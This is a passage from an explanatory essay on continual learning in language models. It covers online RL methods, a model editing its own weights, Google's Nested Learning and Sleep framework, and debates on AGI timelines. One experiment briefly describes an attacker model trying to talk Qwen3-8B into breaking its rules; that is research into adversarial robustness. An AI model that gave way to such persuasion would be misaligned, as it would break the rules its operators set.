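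- The other draws random batches from the buffer, updates a LoRA adapter and loads the new version into the running model. It deletes a conversation after a set number of updates, because old conversations come from a model that behaved differently.

GRPO doesn't suit this setting, because it needs several attempts at the same situation and a real conversation happens only once. The researchers instead used SDPO, as defined by Hübotter and colleagues, along with PPO and REINFORCE++, two reinforcement learning methods that can learn from single attempts.

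In the test, Qwen3-8B had to obey a set of complex rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker changed its approach as the defender improved. There were 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, and the researchers tested the model on every group after each one. The table gives the share of attacks it resisted:

| Method | Groups not yet encountered | Points lost on earlier groups | All groups at the end |
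|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
| Earlier examples in the context window | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

With SDPO, the model improved a great deal after only 100 conversations, and much of the improvement carried over to new scenarios. Putting examples in the context window hardly helped. Reusing old conversations was important. With REINFORCE++, results improved as the system kept each conversation for longer, up to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50. SDPO could still learn from conversations that were 50 updates old.

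This is closer than the other experiments to what Hassabis described at Davos, since the model's behaviour changes through use and the change lasts. But all five groups posed the same kind of problem, so the forgetting score doesn't show whether the model could still read a balance sheet afterwards. An automatic checker also scored every conversation against known rules, but a passing remark about the year-end would have no such score. Fallah and colleagues call the system a prototype and hope to replace the checker with signals from the environment.

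### A model that edits its own weights

An earlier system, by Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, let a model write its own training examples, but ordinary gradient training then made the changes. In November 2026, a model changed its weights without any training. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave Qwen3.5-27B access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems and a programming environment that blocked gradients. The model could run code up to 200 times and run itself up to 20 times. In one session it worked as follows:

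1. It noticed that most of its answers ran out of tokens before it reached a conclusion, although 96% of those it finished were correct.
2. It compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers, and found a direction u in which they differed.
3. It edited late layers to weaken that direction, tested the result and found that it did worse.
4. It moved to layer 8 and replaced two tables of weights W with W − 0.05uuᵀW, which removes 5% of what each table contributes along u.
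5. It tested the edit three times against the original, got better results each time, and submitted it.

On 490 new problems, this edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3%. The researchers then ran eight more sessions, adding a check on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit an edit. The model submitted an edit in three sessions and withdrew its edits in the other five. The best submitted edit added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type, which raised accuracy by 6.6 points, to 63.8%.

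The model found these changes by experiment, and they persist without a longer prompt or extra computation. But they mostly taught it when to stop. Along with the gain, fewer answers ran out of tokens. On one problem, the original model repeated one sentence 549 times until it reached the token limit, while the edited model answered correctly. The test problems came from the same collection as the practice problems, and none of these sessions involved trying to store a new fact such as the June year-end.

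The improvements also did not build on one another, because each session started from the original weights and each submitted edit replaced the one before. Fan and colleagues stress that accuracy rose and never fell over the eight sessions, but three unrelated edits would come out in rising order by chance one time in six.

In another experiment, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one table with noise, and the model then solved none of the maths problems. The undamaged model found the faulty table in this damaged copy and limited its extreme values. The copy's accuracy on the maths problems recovered to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. On image tasks, which the model had not used for the repair, the copy regained 83% of the original's accuracy. The fault-finding is impressive, but the repair only restored lost abilities.

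Size made a large difference. The model with 2 billion weights made no edits, the one with 4 billion damaged itself and withdrew its changes, and the one with 9 billion submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Models larger than the 27-billion-weight one may therefore do better than it did. Fan and colleagues suggest next starting a session from the edited model, which would test whether such edits can accumulate.

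## Google's research on layers that learn at different speeds and a sleep phase

Most of the methods compared above store new knowledge in the same weights or adapter that already hold old knowledge. According to an influential theory in neuroscience, people avoid much of the resulting damage to old knowledge because the brain has two memory stores that learn at different speeds. Researchers at Google have built language models with a similar design.

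### Fast and slow learning in the brain

James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly set out the theory of complementary learning systems in 1995. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly records particular experiences, such as what a client said on Monday. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, slowly builds general knowledge, such as how accounting works. If the neocortex learned every experience quickly, new memories would overwrite old ones, as they did in the artificial networks of the time. Instead, the hippocampus replays recent experiences, often during sleep, and the neocortex learns them gradually, mixed with older ones. Similarly, the two-weight model described earlier solved both tasks only when it trained on the old example alongside the new one.

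Hassabis, Dharshan Kumaran and McClelland updated the theory in 2016 in *What Learning Systems Do Intelligent Agents Need?* They gave replay a larger role, since the brain can replay some experiences more than others depending on its goals. They also accepted that the neocortex can learn quickly when new information fits what it already knows. On this view, an accountant should find it easier to learn that a firm's year ends in June, which fits what accountants know about firms, than that a metal melts when cooled.

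In the Y Combinator talk, Hassabis described his doctoral work on amnesia as a study of how the hippocampus integrates new knowledge "gracefully" with old. He also said that DeepMind borrowed replay from neuroscience for DQN, its 2013 program for playing Atari games, which went over successful attempts many times. (The published DQN drew on its past moves at random, whether or not they had gone well.)

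Behrouz and colleagues model their method on two stages of sleep. In slow-wave sleep, the hippocampus and neocortex exchange signals, and the brain turns recent experiences into general knowledge instead of copying them exactly. In REM sleep, the stage most associated with dreaming, the brain seems to strengthen new connections and combine new information with old. Hassabis's account differs slightly in that he linked replay specifically to REM sleep. The brain also begins to stabilize memories while a person is awake. Google's Nested Learning project imitates that waking process, and its later Sleep framework adds the overnight stages.

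### Blocks that update at different intervals

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention relates the tokens in the context window to one another, and a feed-forward block then processes each token using weights set in training. *Nested Learning* treats these parts as two extremes in how quickly they adapt. Attention responds to every new token but retains nothing once the context is gone. The feed-forward block keeps what it learned in training, but its weights don't change afterward, so nothing from the context is stored in them.

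To fill the gap, the paper replaces the single feed-forward block with a chain of them, which it calls a continuum memory system. Each token passes through every block in turn, and each block has its own update interval, C. After i tokens:

- if i is a multiple of C, new weights = old weights − Σ (learning rate × gradient), summed over the last C tokens;
- otherwise, the weights stay the same.

This is the gradient step from ordinary training, except that it continues while the model reads new text.

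Over 1,000 tokens, blocks that update every 1, 10 and 100 tokens will update 1,000, 100 and 10 times respectively. Suppose the accountant's correction about June comes in the first 100 tokens. The slow block's update at token 100 draws on the correction and everything else in that stretch. The conversation then turns to holiday pay. By token 199, the fast block has updated another 99 times and the middle one nine times, and either may have lost the correction, but the slow block hasn't changed since token 100.

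The interval determines when a block changes but not how much. If all three blocks had the same learning rate and similar gradients, they would change by about the same amount over the 1,000 tokens, because each of the slow block's ten steps adds up 100 gradients. To make the slow block change less overall, the developer must also give it a lower learning rate, which the rule allows.

Hope, the paper's full design, combines this chain with a small memory network that replaces attention. The network changes as it processes text and generates its own training targets. A version of Hope with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, averaged 58.0% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 53.4% for a transformer of the same size. Removing the chain of blocks lowered Hope's score by less than a point, so most of that lead came from other parts of the design.

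Hope was much worse than a transformer at finding exact details in a long text. A variant that keeps ordinary attention did about as well as the transformer. These are scores out of 100 on texts of 16,000 tokens:

| Task | Transformer | Hope | Hope with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one long random code | 40.8 | 24.8 | 42.4 |
| Find the line that belongs to one of several keys | 61.4 | 14.8 | 60.8 |

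An assistant needs this ability to find a date in a contract, so the variant with attention looks more useful for office work. It can also be built from existing models. For most of its continual learning tests, the team took Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights, assigned their feed-forward blocks different update intervals and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. Sutton and Javed's approach, by contrast, requires training a model from scratch.

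### Why different speeds only postpone forgetting

In the example above, all three blocks update together at token 200, because 200 is a multiple of 1, 10 and 100. Behrouz and colleagues acknowledge that catastrophic forgetting can happen at such moments. Between these joint updates, a slower block may still hold information that a faster one has lost. *Nested Learning* argues that the faster block can recover this information, because training links the blocks' starting weights.

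Capacity is the more basic limit. The chain has a fixed number of weights, so after enough new material it must lose some of what it stored. *Nested Learning* calls forgetting a natural consequence of compression and concludes that Hope has not solved it in general. Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) were bolder in Google's announcement, *Introducing Nested Learning*, where they said the aim was to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting.

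### How the Sleep framework moves knowledge into slower blocks

In the Sleep framework, a model alternates between waking, when it takes in new text, and sleeping, when it works only on what it already has. Behrouz and colleagues released an early version in September 2025 and published the framework in June 2026. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented it to a wider audience on 27 October.

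A sleep comes just before one of the faster blocks is due to update, because the update might erase what that block has learned. If one block updates every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000, the faster block passes on its knowledge ten times before the slower one has an update of its own. Each block consists of several small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them to use. A transfer then goes as follows:

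1. The training program calculates the fast block's new weights but doesn't apply them yet.
2. It activates a new expert in the slower block, made of two thin tables like those in a LoRA adapter. To keep the software simple, the developer can include these tables from the start and mask them until the model needs them.
3. It sets up two versions of the model. The teacher is the model as it stands. The student has the fast block's new weights and the new expert, but not the experts that the fast block gained in earlier sleeps.
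4. The teacher generates text, and the training program adjusts the new expert until the student behaves like the teacher.
5. The program applies the fast block's new weights and clears its old experts, which frees them for later use.

Behrouz and colleagues call this knowledge seeding. Distillation usually goes from a large model to a small one, but here the teacher is smaller because it lacks the new expert. All other weights stay fixed in step 4, so training the expert can't overwrite them. The expert can still change the model's answers once the router starts using it.

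Distillation alone wasn't enough. The student had the teacher's knowledge, Behrouz and colleagues found, but made poor use of it. They therefore added a reinforcement learning exercise in which the student sees the beginning of a text by the teacher and has to continue it:

reward = γ × (same meaning) + (1 − γ) × (similar wording)

A separate model judges whether the student's continuation means the same as the teacher's, and gives 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. To calculate similarity of wording, the number of edits needed to turn one continuation into the other is divided by the length of the longer one, and the result is subtracted from 1. The similarity is set to zero if the edits exceed a threshold. For example, if the teacher's continuation has ten tokens and the student gets two wrong, the similarity is 0.8. If the judge also gives 1 for meaning and γ is one half, the reward is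 0.9.

The transfer covers only what comes up in the generated text. If none of that text depends on the June year-end, the training does not encourage the student to retain it.

### Dreaming

After this transfer, the model practises on examples it has written itself, which Behrouz and colleagues call dreaming. (Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) uses the same word for organizing an agent's memory.) The method extends the one by Zweiger and colleagues, mentioned earlier, in which a model writes its own training data:

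1. The model reads a text and writes a number of training examples, or dreams, based on it. The router also brings in a random expert, so that unrelated knowledge gets mixed in.
2. The training program calculates the gradient that each dream would produce, uses it to score the dream's importance, and keeps the highest-scoring dreams plus a few random ones.
3. It fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each remaining dream.
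4. It tests each copy on a related task. A dream earns a reward of 1 if its copy improved and 0 if not, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write dreams that help.

A dream about the firm's year-end might be the statement that its first quarter starts in July. This statement resembles the varied examples that worked best in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment with twenty invented facts. But step 4 requires a test with known answers, and a chat has no such test.

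### Learning facts and solving puzzles

To test how well the model learns facts, Behrouz and colleagues used passages from SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia extracts with questions. They followed Zweiger and colleagues' set-up, which used a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. The model had to answer without the passage in its context window. It learned either one passage at a time or 200 passages in a single training run, with 974 questions about them:

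| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning without dreams | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| Zweiger and colleagues' method | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, ordinary transformer | 48.1% | 44.3% |
| Sleep, four memory levels | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| – without selecting dreams by gradient | 47.1% | 45.2% |
| – without the random expert | 48.0% | 44.7% |
| – without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

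With 200 passages, the full method scored 14.3 points higher than the untrained model. Removing the dreaming step cut that gain by 10 points. The full method beat Zweiger and colleagues' method by 3 points, or about 29 questions, but still got more than half of the answers wrong.

This experiment tests learning but not retention, because the model trained on all 200 passages together and never had to retain the first passage while learning the last.

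The other test of the full method used visual puzzles from ARC, in which the model has to infer a rule from a few examples. The researchers trained a billion-weight Llama model on 11 puzzles and tested it on eight new ones. The model generated five dreams for each new puzzle and tried each dream separately, for a total of 40 attempts. Sleep succeeded in 80% of them and Zweiger and colleagues' method in 72.5%, a difference of three attempts. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples without learning how to dream solved 10%, and putting examples in the context window solved none. The researchers had filtered out puzzles that standard methods couldn't solve.

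### Retaining categories and languages

Two experiments tested whether the model retains earlier material. The researchers left out dreaming in both and used only the transfer into slower blocks.

In class-incremental learning, new categories arrive in stages, and the model must then choose among all of them. Behrouz and colleagues tested this with 150 kinds of customer requests, 77 kinds of questions from bank customers, and Wikipedia descriptions on 70 topics. Using Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, they compared Sleep with elastic weight consolidation, examples in the context window, InCA (which adds an external learner to in-context learning), and Hope without sleep. Their published charts show Sleep with the highest accuracy on all three collections. This is the best evidence that sleep itself helps, because Hope without sleep has the same architecture.

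For the translation test, the model read material on Manchu and Kalamang, two languages not in its training data, and then translated phrases from both into English. When it learned them one after the other using only its context window, its scores fell almost to their level before it read anything. With three stages of consolidation, the model nearly matched the scores it got when it learned each language separately. IT之家's *告别知识截止日* (2026), a Chinese news report on Google's post, describes the loss as close to zero. Supervised fine-tuning and Cartridges each caused catastrophic forgetting in at least one language.

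However, *Nested Learning* had already reported nearly the same result for Hope without a sleep phase. In that paper too, a version with three extra memory levels almost recovered its scores from learning each language separately. The translation test therefore supports having several speeds of learning, but it provides little evidence about sleep. Two languages are also a very short sequence compared with what someone learns in a year at work.

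### Long texts and mathematics

The long-text results raise the same difficulty. BABILong hides the facts needed to answer a question in a lot of irrelevant text. According to Behrouz and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini failed at around 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, while Hope with sleep remained almost perfect up to 10 million. At 10,000 tokens each working day, 10 million tokens would cover about four years of the accountant's conversations. Behrouz and colleagues credit sleep for Hope's result. But *Nested Learning* reported that Hope held up at 10 million tokens without sleep, and credited the chain of blocks.

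Fine-tuning on the benchmark also helped Hope and the other small models, which all did much worse without it. The GPT models, which are now old, were tested without this fine-tuning.

On shorter texts, such as medical records and research papers, more stages of consolidation gave better results. Performance fell when the researchers made the slowest block update more often. *Nested Learning* had found both patterns too. It left Cartridges out of this comparison because Hope uses more memory and the amounts of computation differ so much. The Sleep paper includes Cartridges and reports that Hope did better, but doesn't mention equalizing memory or computation.

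For mathematics, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with the transfer stage and tested it on problems from three American competitions, averaging 16 attempts at each problem. OPSD is a form of self-distillation in which the teacher sees a correct solution:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 73.8 | 68.1 | 42.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.5 | 66.4 | 43.7 |
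| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 76.4 | 68.1 | 44.9 |
| Self-distillation (OPSD) | 76.6 | 67.4 | 45.1 |
| OPSD with new experts | 77.9 | 68.2 | 45.9 |
| Sleep | 79.2 | 69.0 | 46.1 |
| – without imitation exercise | 76.8 | 67.9 | 45.0 |
| – without reward for meaning | 78.9 | 69.2 | 44.5 |
| – without new experts | 78.2 | 67.9 | 44.9 |

Sleep scored highest on every test, and again with a model of 1.7 billion weights, where it scored 53.2, 40.2 and 29.3. The margins are small. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so Sleep's 2.6-point lead over OPSD on the 2024 exam is less than one extra problem solved per attempt.

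Behrouz and colleagues conclude that every component helps, which is mostly right, although the model did slightly better on AIME 2025 without the reward for meaning. The new experts added about a point on each test. They are the method's main protection against forgetting, but these math tests don't measure forgetting, so they are a poor guide to the experts' value. The paper has no corresponding ablation for the category or translation tests.

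### Measured against what Hassabis asked for

Google announced Nested Learning two months before Hassabis said at Davos that nobody had cracked a technique for changing the model over time. The sleep phase comes closer to his description than saved notes do. In the SQuAD test, the model could answer questions about what it had read with nothing in its context window only because its weights had changed.

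The method hasn't yet been shown to learn "out in the wild". Researchers chose the material, and dreaming depended on tasks they could score. The weights belonged to one shared model, so nothing would confine the June year-end to one firm. The researchers tested retention only without dreaming, so the results don't show whether a model could repeat the whole cycle night after night without damage. Behrouz and colleagues argue that consolidating first makes dreaming safer, which is plausible but would need a longer experiment to test.

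The largest model in the Sleep experiments had 8 billion weights, far fewer than a leading commercial model has. A larger model might do better, as larger models did with self-distillation, but it would cost more to train.

The model's growth could also become a problem. A fast block's extra experts are temporary, because the program clears them after passing on their knowledge. The slowest block has no slower block to pass knowledge to, so its experts accumulate. The experiments used five additional blocks with an inner width of 64. In a model with 32 layers that represents each token by 4,096 numbers, one such expert has 2 × 64 × 4,096, or about 524,000 weights. If every layer gained one permanent expert a night, the model would grow by 17 million weights a night and 6 billion a year. The router can keep the computation per token constant by using only a few experts at a time, but the system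 still has to store them all. If the developer fixes the number of experts in advance, the model will eventually use them all and have to overwrite something.

Each sleep also takes computing time, four times as much as supervised fine-tuning for the same number of training steps. Behrouz and colleagues reply that their method needs less time for a given result, since fine-tuning took 3.6 to 4.8 times as long to reach the same mathematics scores. But that comparison covers a single training run. The mathematics run had 100 steps with 32 examples each. If a model slept after every 1,000 tokens and each sleep took 100 such steps, it would train on 32,000 examples to absorb one day's conversation with the accountant. A practical system would need much shorter or rarer sleeps, and the published results don't show how well those would work.

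All these results come from the Google and Cornell researchers who developed the method, and it is unclear whether anyone else has reproduced them. Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, tested a different method with a similar name. Before their model clears its stored keys and values, it goes over the recent text several times and writes it into fast-changing weights. More passes improved its results, especially on problems that required deeper reasoning. This supports the general idea of processing text offline but doesn't test Google's version. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) borrows the idea of memories at several speeds but builds them as stores of earlier prompts and responses, so it doesn't test Hope either.

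The Sleep experiments used Llama and Qwen models, and the paper doesn't say that any Gemini product uses the method.

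## Whether AGI could arrive without continual learning

Commercial assistants still learn about their users mainly through notes, not by changing their weights. Leading AI researchers disagree about whether AGI requires a model that changes with experience, or whether long context windows and good notes can make up for frozen weights. AGI could come sooner if they can, but otherwise it has to wait until methods like Google's succeed on the largest models.

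### Amodei's case for long contexts

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks continual learning may turn out not to be a separate problem. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued the opposite to him, giving the example of a video editor who, after six months in a job, understands the client's preferences and audience. Patel doubted that current models could match that.

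Amodei expects broader training to close much of the gap. Developers began reinforcement learning with narrow tasks such as maths competitions, moved on to code and are now adding many other kinds. He thinks models will increasingly generalize from these to work they haven't practised, so a model would start a job already knowing much of what a new employee has to learn. The rest could go into the context window. He said trained models with a million-token window are "very good at learning and adapting within that context".

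Amodei accepts that models need trillions of tokens of pretraining data, far more than any person reads. But a model starts from random weights, while a person starts with a brain shaped by evolution, so he places pretraining somewhere between evolution and human learning.

Programming is Amodei's best example of a model getting from its context window what a person would learn on the job. A new engineer may need months to understand a company's code, whereas a model can read the code and start work. Patel thought programming was a special case, because the code itself records most of what an engineer needs to know, and few other jobs leave such a record. Both points are fair, and together they suggest that Amodei's argument is strongest for jobs where most of the necessary knowledge is written down.

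A longer context window would cover more of a job. At 30,000 tokens a day, 15 million tokens would hold 500 working days, or about two years. Amodei said that the only obstacle to longer contexts is inference, the computation needed to run a model. That obstacle is large in a standard transformer, where a window 15 times longer needs 225 times as many comparisons between tokens, but overcoming it is an engineering problem that doesn't require a new idea.

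Dan Biderman, whose start-up Engram works on memory for AI models, doubts that storing more text is enough. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, he said that people should keep taking notes, but that they also come back to work the next day with "some new intuition about how things should be". He expects people will soon generate tens of millions of tokens a day. Even ten million a day would fill the 15-million-token window in a day and a half. Biderman has a commercial interest in this argument, as Amodei does in his.

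Amodei doesn't think AGI has already arrived. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he said that if anyone had a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", everyone would know.

### Hassabis's one or two further ideas

Hassabis expects AGI to be built on a foundation model, and by April he thought there was about an even chance that it would need one or two further ideas. Amodei says only that continual learning may not be a barrier, so their views are closer than they seem.

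The evidence on notes and context windows is mixed, which is consistent with this middle position. In the tests described earlier, a model used facts more reliably from its prompt than from its weights, but agents that kept their whole history often persisted in early mistakes. A longer context window would let such an agent keep more of its history but wouldn't help it identify which old conclusions to drop.

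The position is hard to test, however, because Hassabis hasn't said what would count as a breakthrough. If a laboratory reached AGI using a model with fixed weights, a context window of 100 million tokens and a new way of searching that window, Amodei could call it scaling and Hassabis could call it a breakthrough.

### Sutton and Javed's big world

Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed, the founders of Oak Lab, think that an intelligent system can never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they base this on what they call the big world hypothesis, which is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, and the agent does best to fit that approximation to the part of the world it is in.

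A toy example shows why the timing of learning matters. Suppose the world contains a million facts, a model can hold 1,000 of them, and each job needs a different 1,000. If the developer picks the facts at random before release, the model will hold, on average, one of the facts a given job needs. If the model learns its facts after it starts the job, it can hold all 1,000. Real developers choose much better than at random, and their models hold a great deal, but before release no developer can include what will happen in a firm next year.

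Developers might try to cover more of the world in advance by generating synthetic data. Sutton called this "just a big mistake", because a program that generates data can only produce a small world and could not reveal what is in another person's mind. Javed added that somebody has to decide which synthetic data is good. For example, a company training a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, would first need experts who understood the problem.

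Sonya Huang, one of the hosts, objected that many newer self-driving car companies successfully train mainly in simulation. Javed replied that their engineers had to keep finding and correcting differences between the simulator and real roads, and asked why the agent couldn't do that itself. He makes a good argument about the work simulation requires, but he implicitly concedes that people can simulate some parts of the world well enough to be useful.

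The big world hypothesis implies that a system must keep learning, but not that it must do so by changing its weights. In the toy example, the model could load the 1,000 facts into its context window when it starts the job. When Huang mentioned saved memories and in-context learning, Sutton answered, "Their weights never change". That is true, but it doesn't explain why learning would require changing the weights.

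Javed gave a fuller reason, using the example of people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. They cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to again by watching their feet. After 20 years of relying on one set of signals to walk, they have to rebuild the skill around another. A note saying "watch your feet" would hardly rebuild that skill in a person, and it is at least doubtful that notes could do it for a robot. The example is less convincing for office work, where a model can often follow written instructions straight away.

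Javed also named an exception to the rule that products don't learn. Cursor, which makes programming software, updates its Tab and Composer models with user data, and he counted both as continual learning. As he understands it, Cursor pools data from many users into one update, which avoids the damage that training on single examples would do. But anything specific that one user tries to teach such a model is mixed with everyone else's data. The model would either fail to learn the accountant's June year-end or, worse, apply it to every firm.

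### Three days of work without new weights

The record of 2026 supports Amodei more than the other two. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, measured public models' time horizons in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

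In twenty-seven hours, which is more than three working days, a skilled person would learn a good deal about the task, such as which approaches fail. The models managed with what they could keep in their context windows and files. Amodei told the columnist Ross Douthat in February that agents "don't learn continuously" and that Anthropic deploys them with "a fixed set of weights". So for work lasting a few days, frozen weights are much less of a handicap than the phrase "goldfish brain" suggests.

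Six months in a job is about 1,000 working hours, 37 times as long as 27 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling at the current rate, it would reach that length after 5.2 doublings, or about 19 months, in mid-2028.

But a 1,000-hour task differs from six months in a job. A test task comes with instructions and a way of checking the answer, so a suitably skilled person could begin at once. A new accountant spends much of the first six months learning things nobody has written down, such as which client always sends invoices late or which partner says "fine" when they disagree. The tests also treat each task separately, so they measure how well a model does one long piece of work, but not whether it improves as it does more work for the same firm.

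AI systems also proved several famous conjectures during the year. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solution to many optimization problems. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that a system from the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, on the third day of a run. The system used an Anthropic model that is not public.

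The weights may not have stayed fixed in all of this work. METR tested public models, but the proofs came from the laboratories' own systems or used models that outsiders can't examine, and a developer could train its own model on a problem while trying to solve it. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof did this at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, training on variations of the contest problems during the attempt. If any of the 2026 systems did the same, its proof would be evidence for learning during use, though only on a problem whose solutions can be scored perfectly.

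Mathematics is a favourable case for a model with frozen weights, because the statement of a conjecture is complete, the relevant literature is public and mostly in the training data, and a proof checker can confirm each step. Such a model can therefore prove a theorem that people had failed to prove for decades without the kind of workplace-specific facts a new employee learns in the first week.

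### Solving a problem and posing one

In January, before these proofs appeared, Hassabis said AGI would have to produce groundbreaking conjectures and not just solve an existing one, according to heise. In April he used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem already posed, and in November AI helped to prove it. He didn't raise his standard in response to the proofs, but the example shows how quickly systems have reached the level just below it.

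The boundary between solving and inventing has also become less clear. According to Aaronson, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that OpenAI's proof introduces a completely new construction. But that construction answered a question someone else had posed. Hassabis makes a similar distinction about Go. AlphaGo's move 37 was new to human players, but he asks whether a system could invent Go itself from a description of what makes a good game.

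His Einstein test is meant to separate the two, and it has more than one version. The version described earlier, from Kanchwala, has a 1911 knowledge cut-off and general relativity as its goal. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes a version that Hassabis proposed in February, in which the system's knowledge stops in 1901 and it has to reproduce Einstein's work of 1905, including special relativity, the photoelectric effect and Brownian motion.

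The earlier date makes the test broader, because the 1905 papers dealt with several subjects. It also removes a large hint, because by 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and predicted that gravity would bend light. A system trained up to that year would start with much of the groundwork for general relativity.

Einstein needed years to get from his first ideas about gravity to the finished theory, partly because he had to learn the geometry it depends on. Mathematicians had already published that geometry, so the system would have learned it in training, before it started on the problem. It would still have to build new concepts and reason with them, and a model with frozen weights would have to keep those concepts in its context window.

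Javed thinks current systems can't do this. In his account, someone who changes a field accumulates knowledge, forms new abstractions from experience and then plans with them. If he is right, invention and continual learning are partly the same problem, and a frozen model would fail the Einstein test. The test could settle that, but it would be difficult to run because existing models have all been trained on text about relativity. A developer would have to train a new model on the much smaller body of text from before the cut-off date and exclude every later document.

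### How Hassabis's forecast moved

| When Hassabis spoke | Forecast for AGI | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Probably three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| April 2026 | A very good chance within five years | By 2031 |
| May 2026 | About 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

The April figure comes from the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻, and the May figure from the Stanford conversation that McDowell published in June. Kanchwala reports the October figure from a profile in *The Wall Street Journal*. In the profile, his forecast from earlier in 2026 is three to five years, which doesn't match what he said at Davos, so Kanchwala calls the exact course of his forecasts disputed.

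Hassabis's January estimate of when AGI will arrive is unclear. On a panel at Davos, he said he was "on the same kind of timeline" as a year before, when he had given a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. Later in the same discussion, he gave a range of five to ten years. These statements are consistent only if five years was his median estimate rather than his earliest.

Going by the table, the middle of Hassabis's range moved from about 2033 to about 2029 between January and October 2026, which is a large change in nine months. But the October forecast is almost the same as the one from January 2025. This suggests that he became more cautious and then returned to his earlier view, perhaps because results in 2026 restored his confidence.

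### Can a forecast be short if the problems are unsolved?

There is an obvious tension between expecting AGI in two or three years and saying that nobody knows how to build part of it. Researchers have studied catastrophic forgetting since 1989, and long-term planning is an old problem too. Forecasting each problem separately would make many people less optimistic. If AGI needed all four items on Hassabis's Davos list, and each had an 80% chance of being solved within three years, the chance of having all four would be

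0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

This assumes that the four are independent, which is unlikely because better memory would probably help with planning too. It also leaves out Hassabis's view that existing methods may be enough. If existing methods alone had a 50% chance of producing AGI in time, and AGI otherwise needed all four solutions, the overall probability would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.41, or about 70%.

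These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how Hassabis can expect AGI soon while considering continual learning unsolved. His forecast depends heavily on the chance that scaling is enough. He also needs some reason to expect that a problem researchers have failed to solve for decades will be solved in the next few years.

Automated research could be that reason. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript of the Davos panel, Amodei told Hassabis and the moderator about a loop in which models good at coding and AI research help to build the next generation, which is then better at both. He said some engineers at Anthropic had already stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote. He thought a model might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work from end to end, and that AI could be better than people at everything in perhaps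 one or two years.

By December, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. That fits the direction of Amodei's forecast, though writing code is only part of an engineer's job. Amodei also named steps that the loop can't speed up as easily, such as making chips and training models. In April, Hassabis called computing power the biggest bottleneck, according to 澎湃新闻. Automated researchers would need a share of that computing power for their experiments.

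Hassabis was less sure that the loop would close without people. He said coding and mathematics are easier to automate because a system can check its answers, whereas testing a prediction in chemistry or physics may require an experiment. In some fields, a laboratory might need AGI to close the loop, in which case the loop couldn't be what produces AGI.

At the end of the panel, he said researchers would have to solve world models and continual learning "if self-improvement doesn't sort of deliver the goods on its own". This made the need for continual learning conditional, though in the same week he told Kantrowitz it was probably among the missing breakthroughs. Automated research might produce a way for models to keep learning, or a system so capable that it wouldn't need to.

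Continual learning looks like a reasonable target for automated research, at least in part. An agent can write a new training method, run it on a small model overnight and measure how much the model forgets. But many methods that worked on a short sequence of tasks have failed on longer ones, and the final test is whether a system is still improving after months of real work. Simulated jobs could shorten that test but might leave out the unwritten details that make real jobs hard to learn. There is little evidence that models can improve themselves in this way. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, a model edited its own weights, but each session started again from the original ones.

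### Legg's Minimal AGI

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and is its chief AGI scientist, uses a lower standard. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes his Minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. Legg expected Full AGI three to six years after Minimal AGI.

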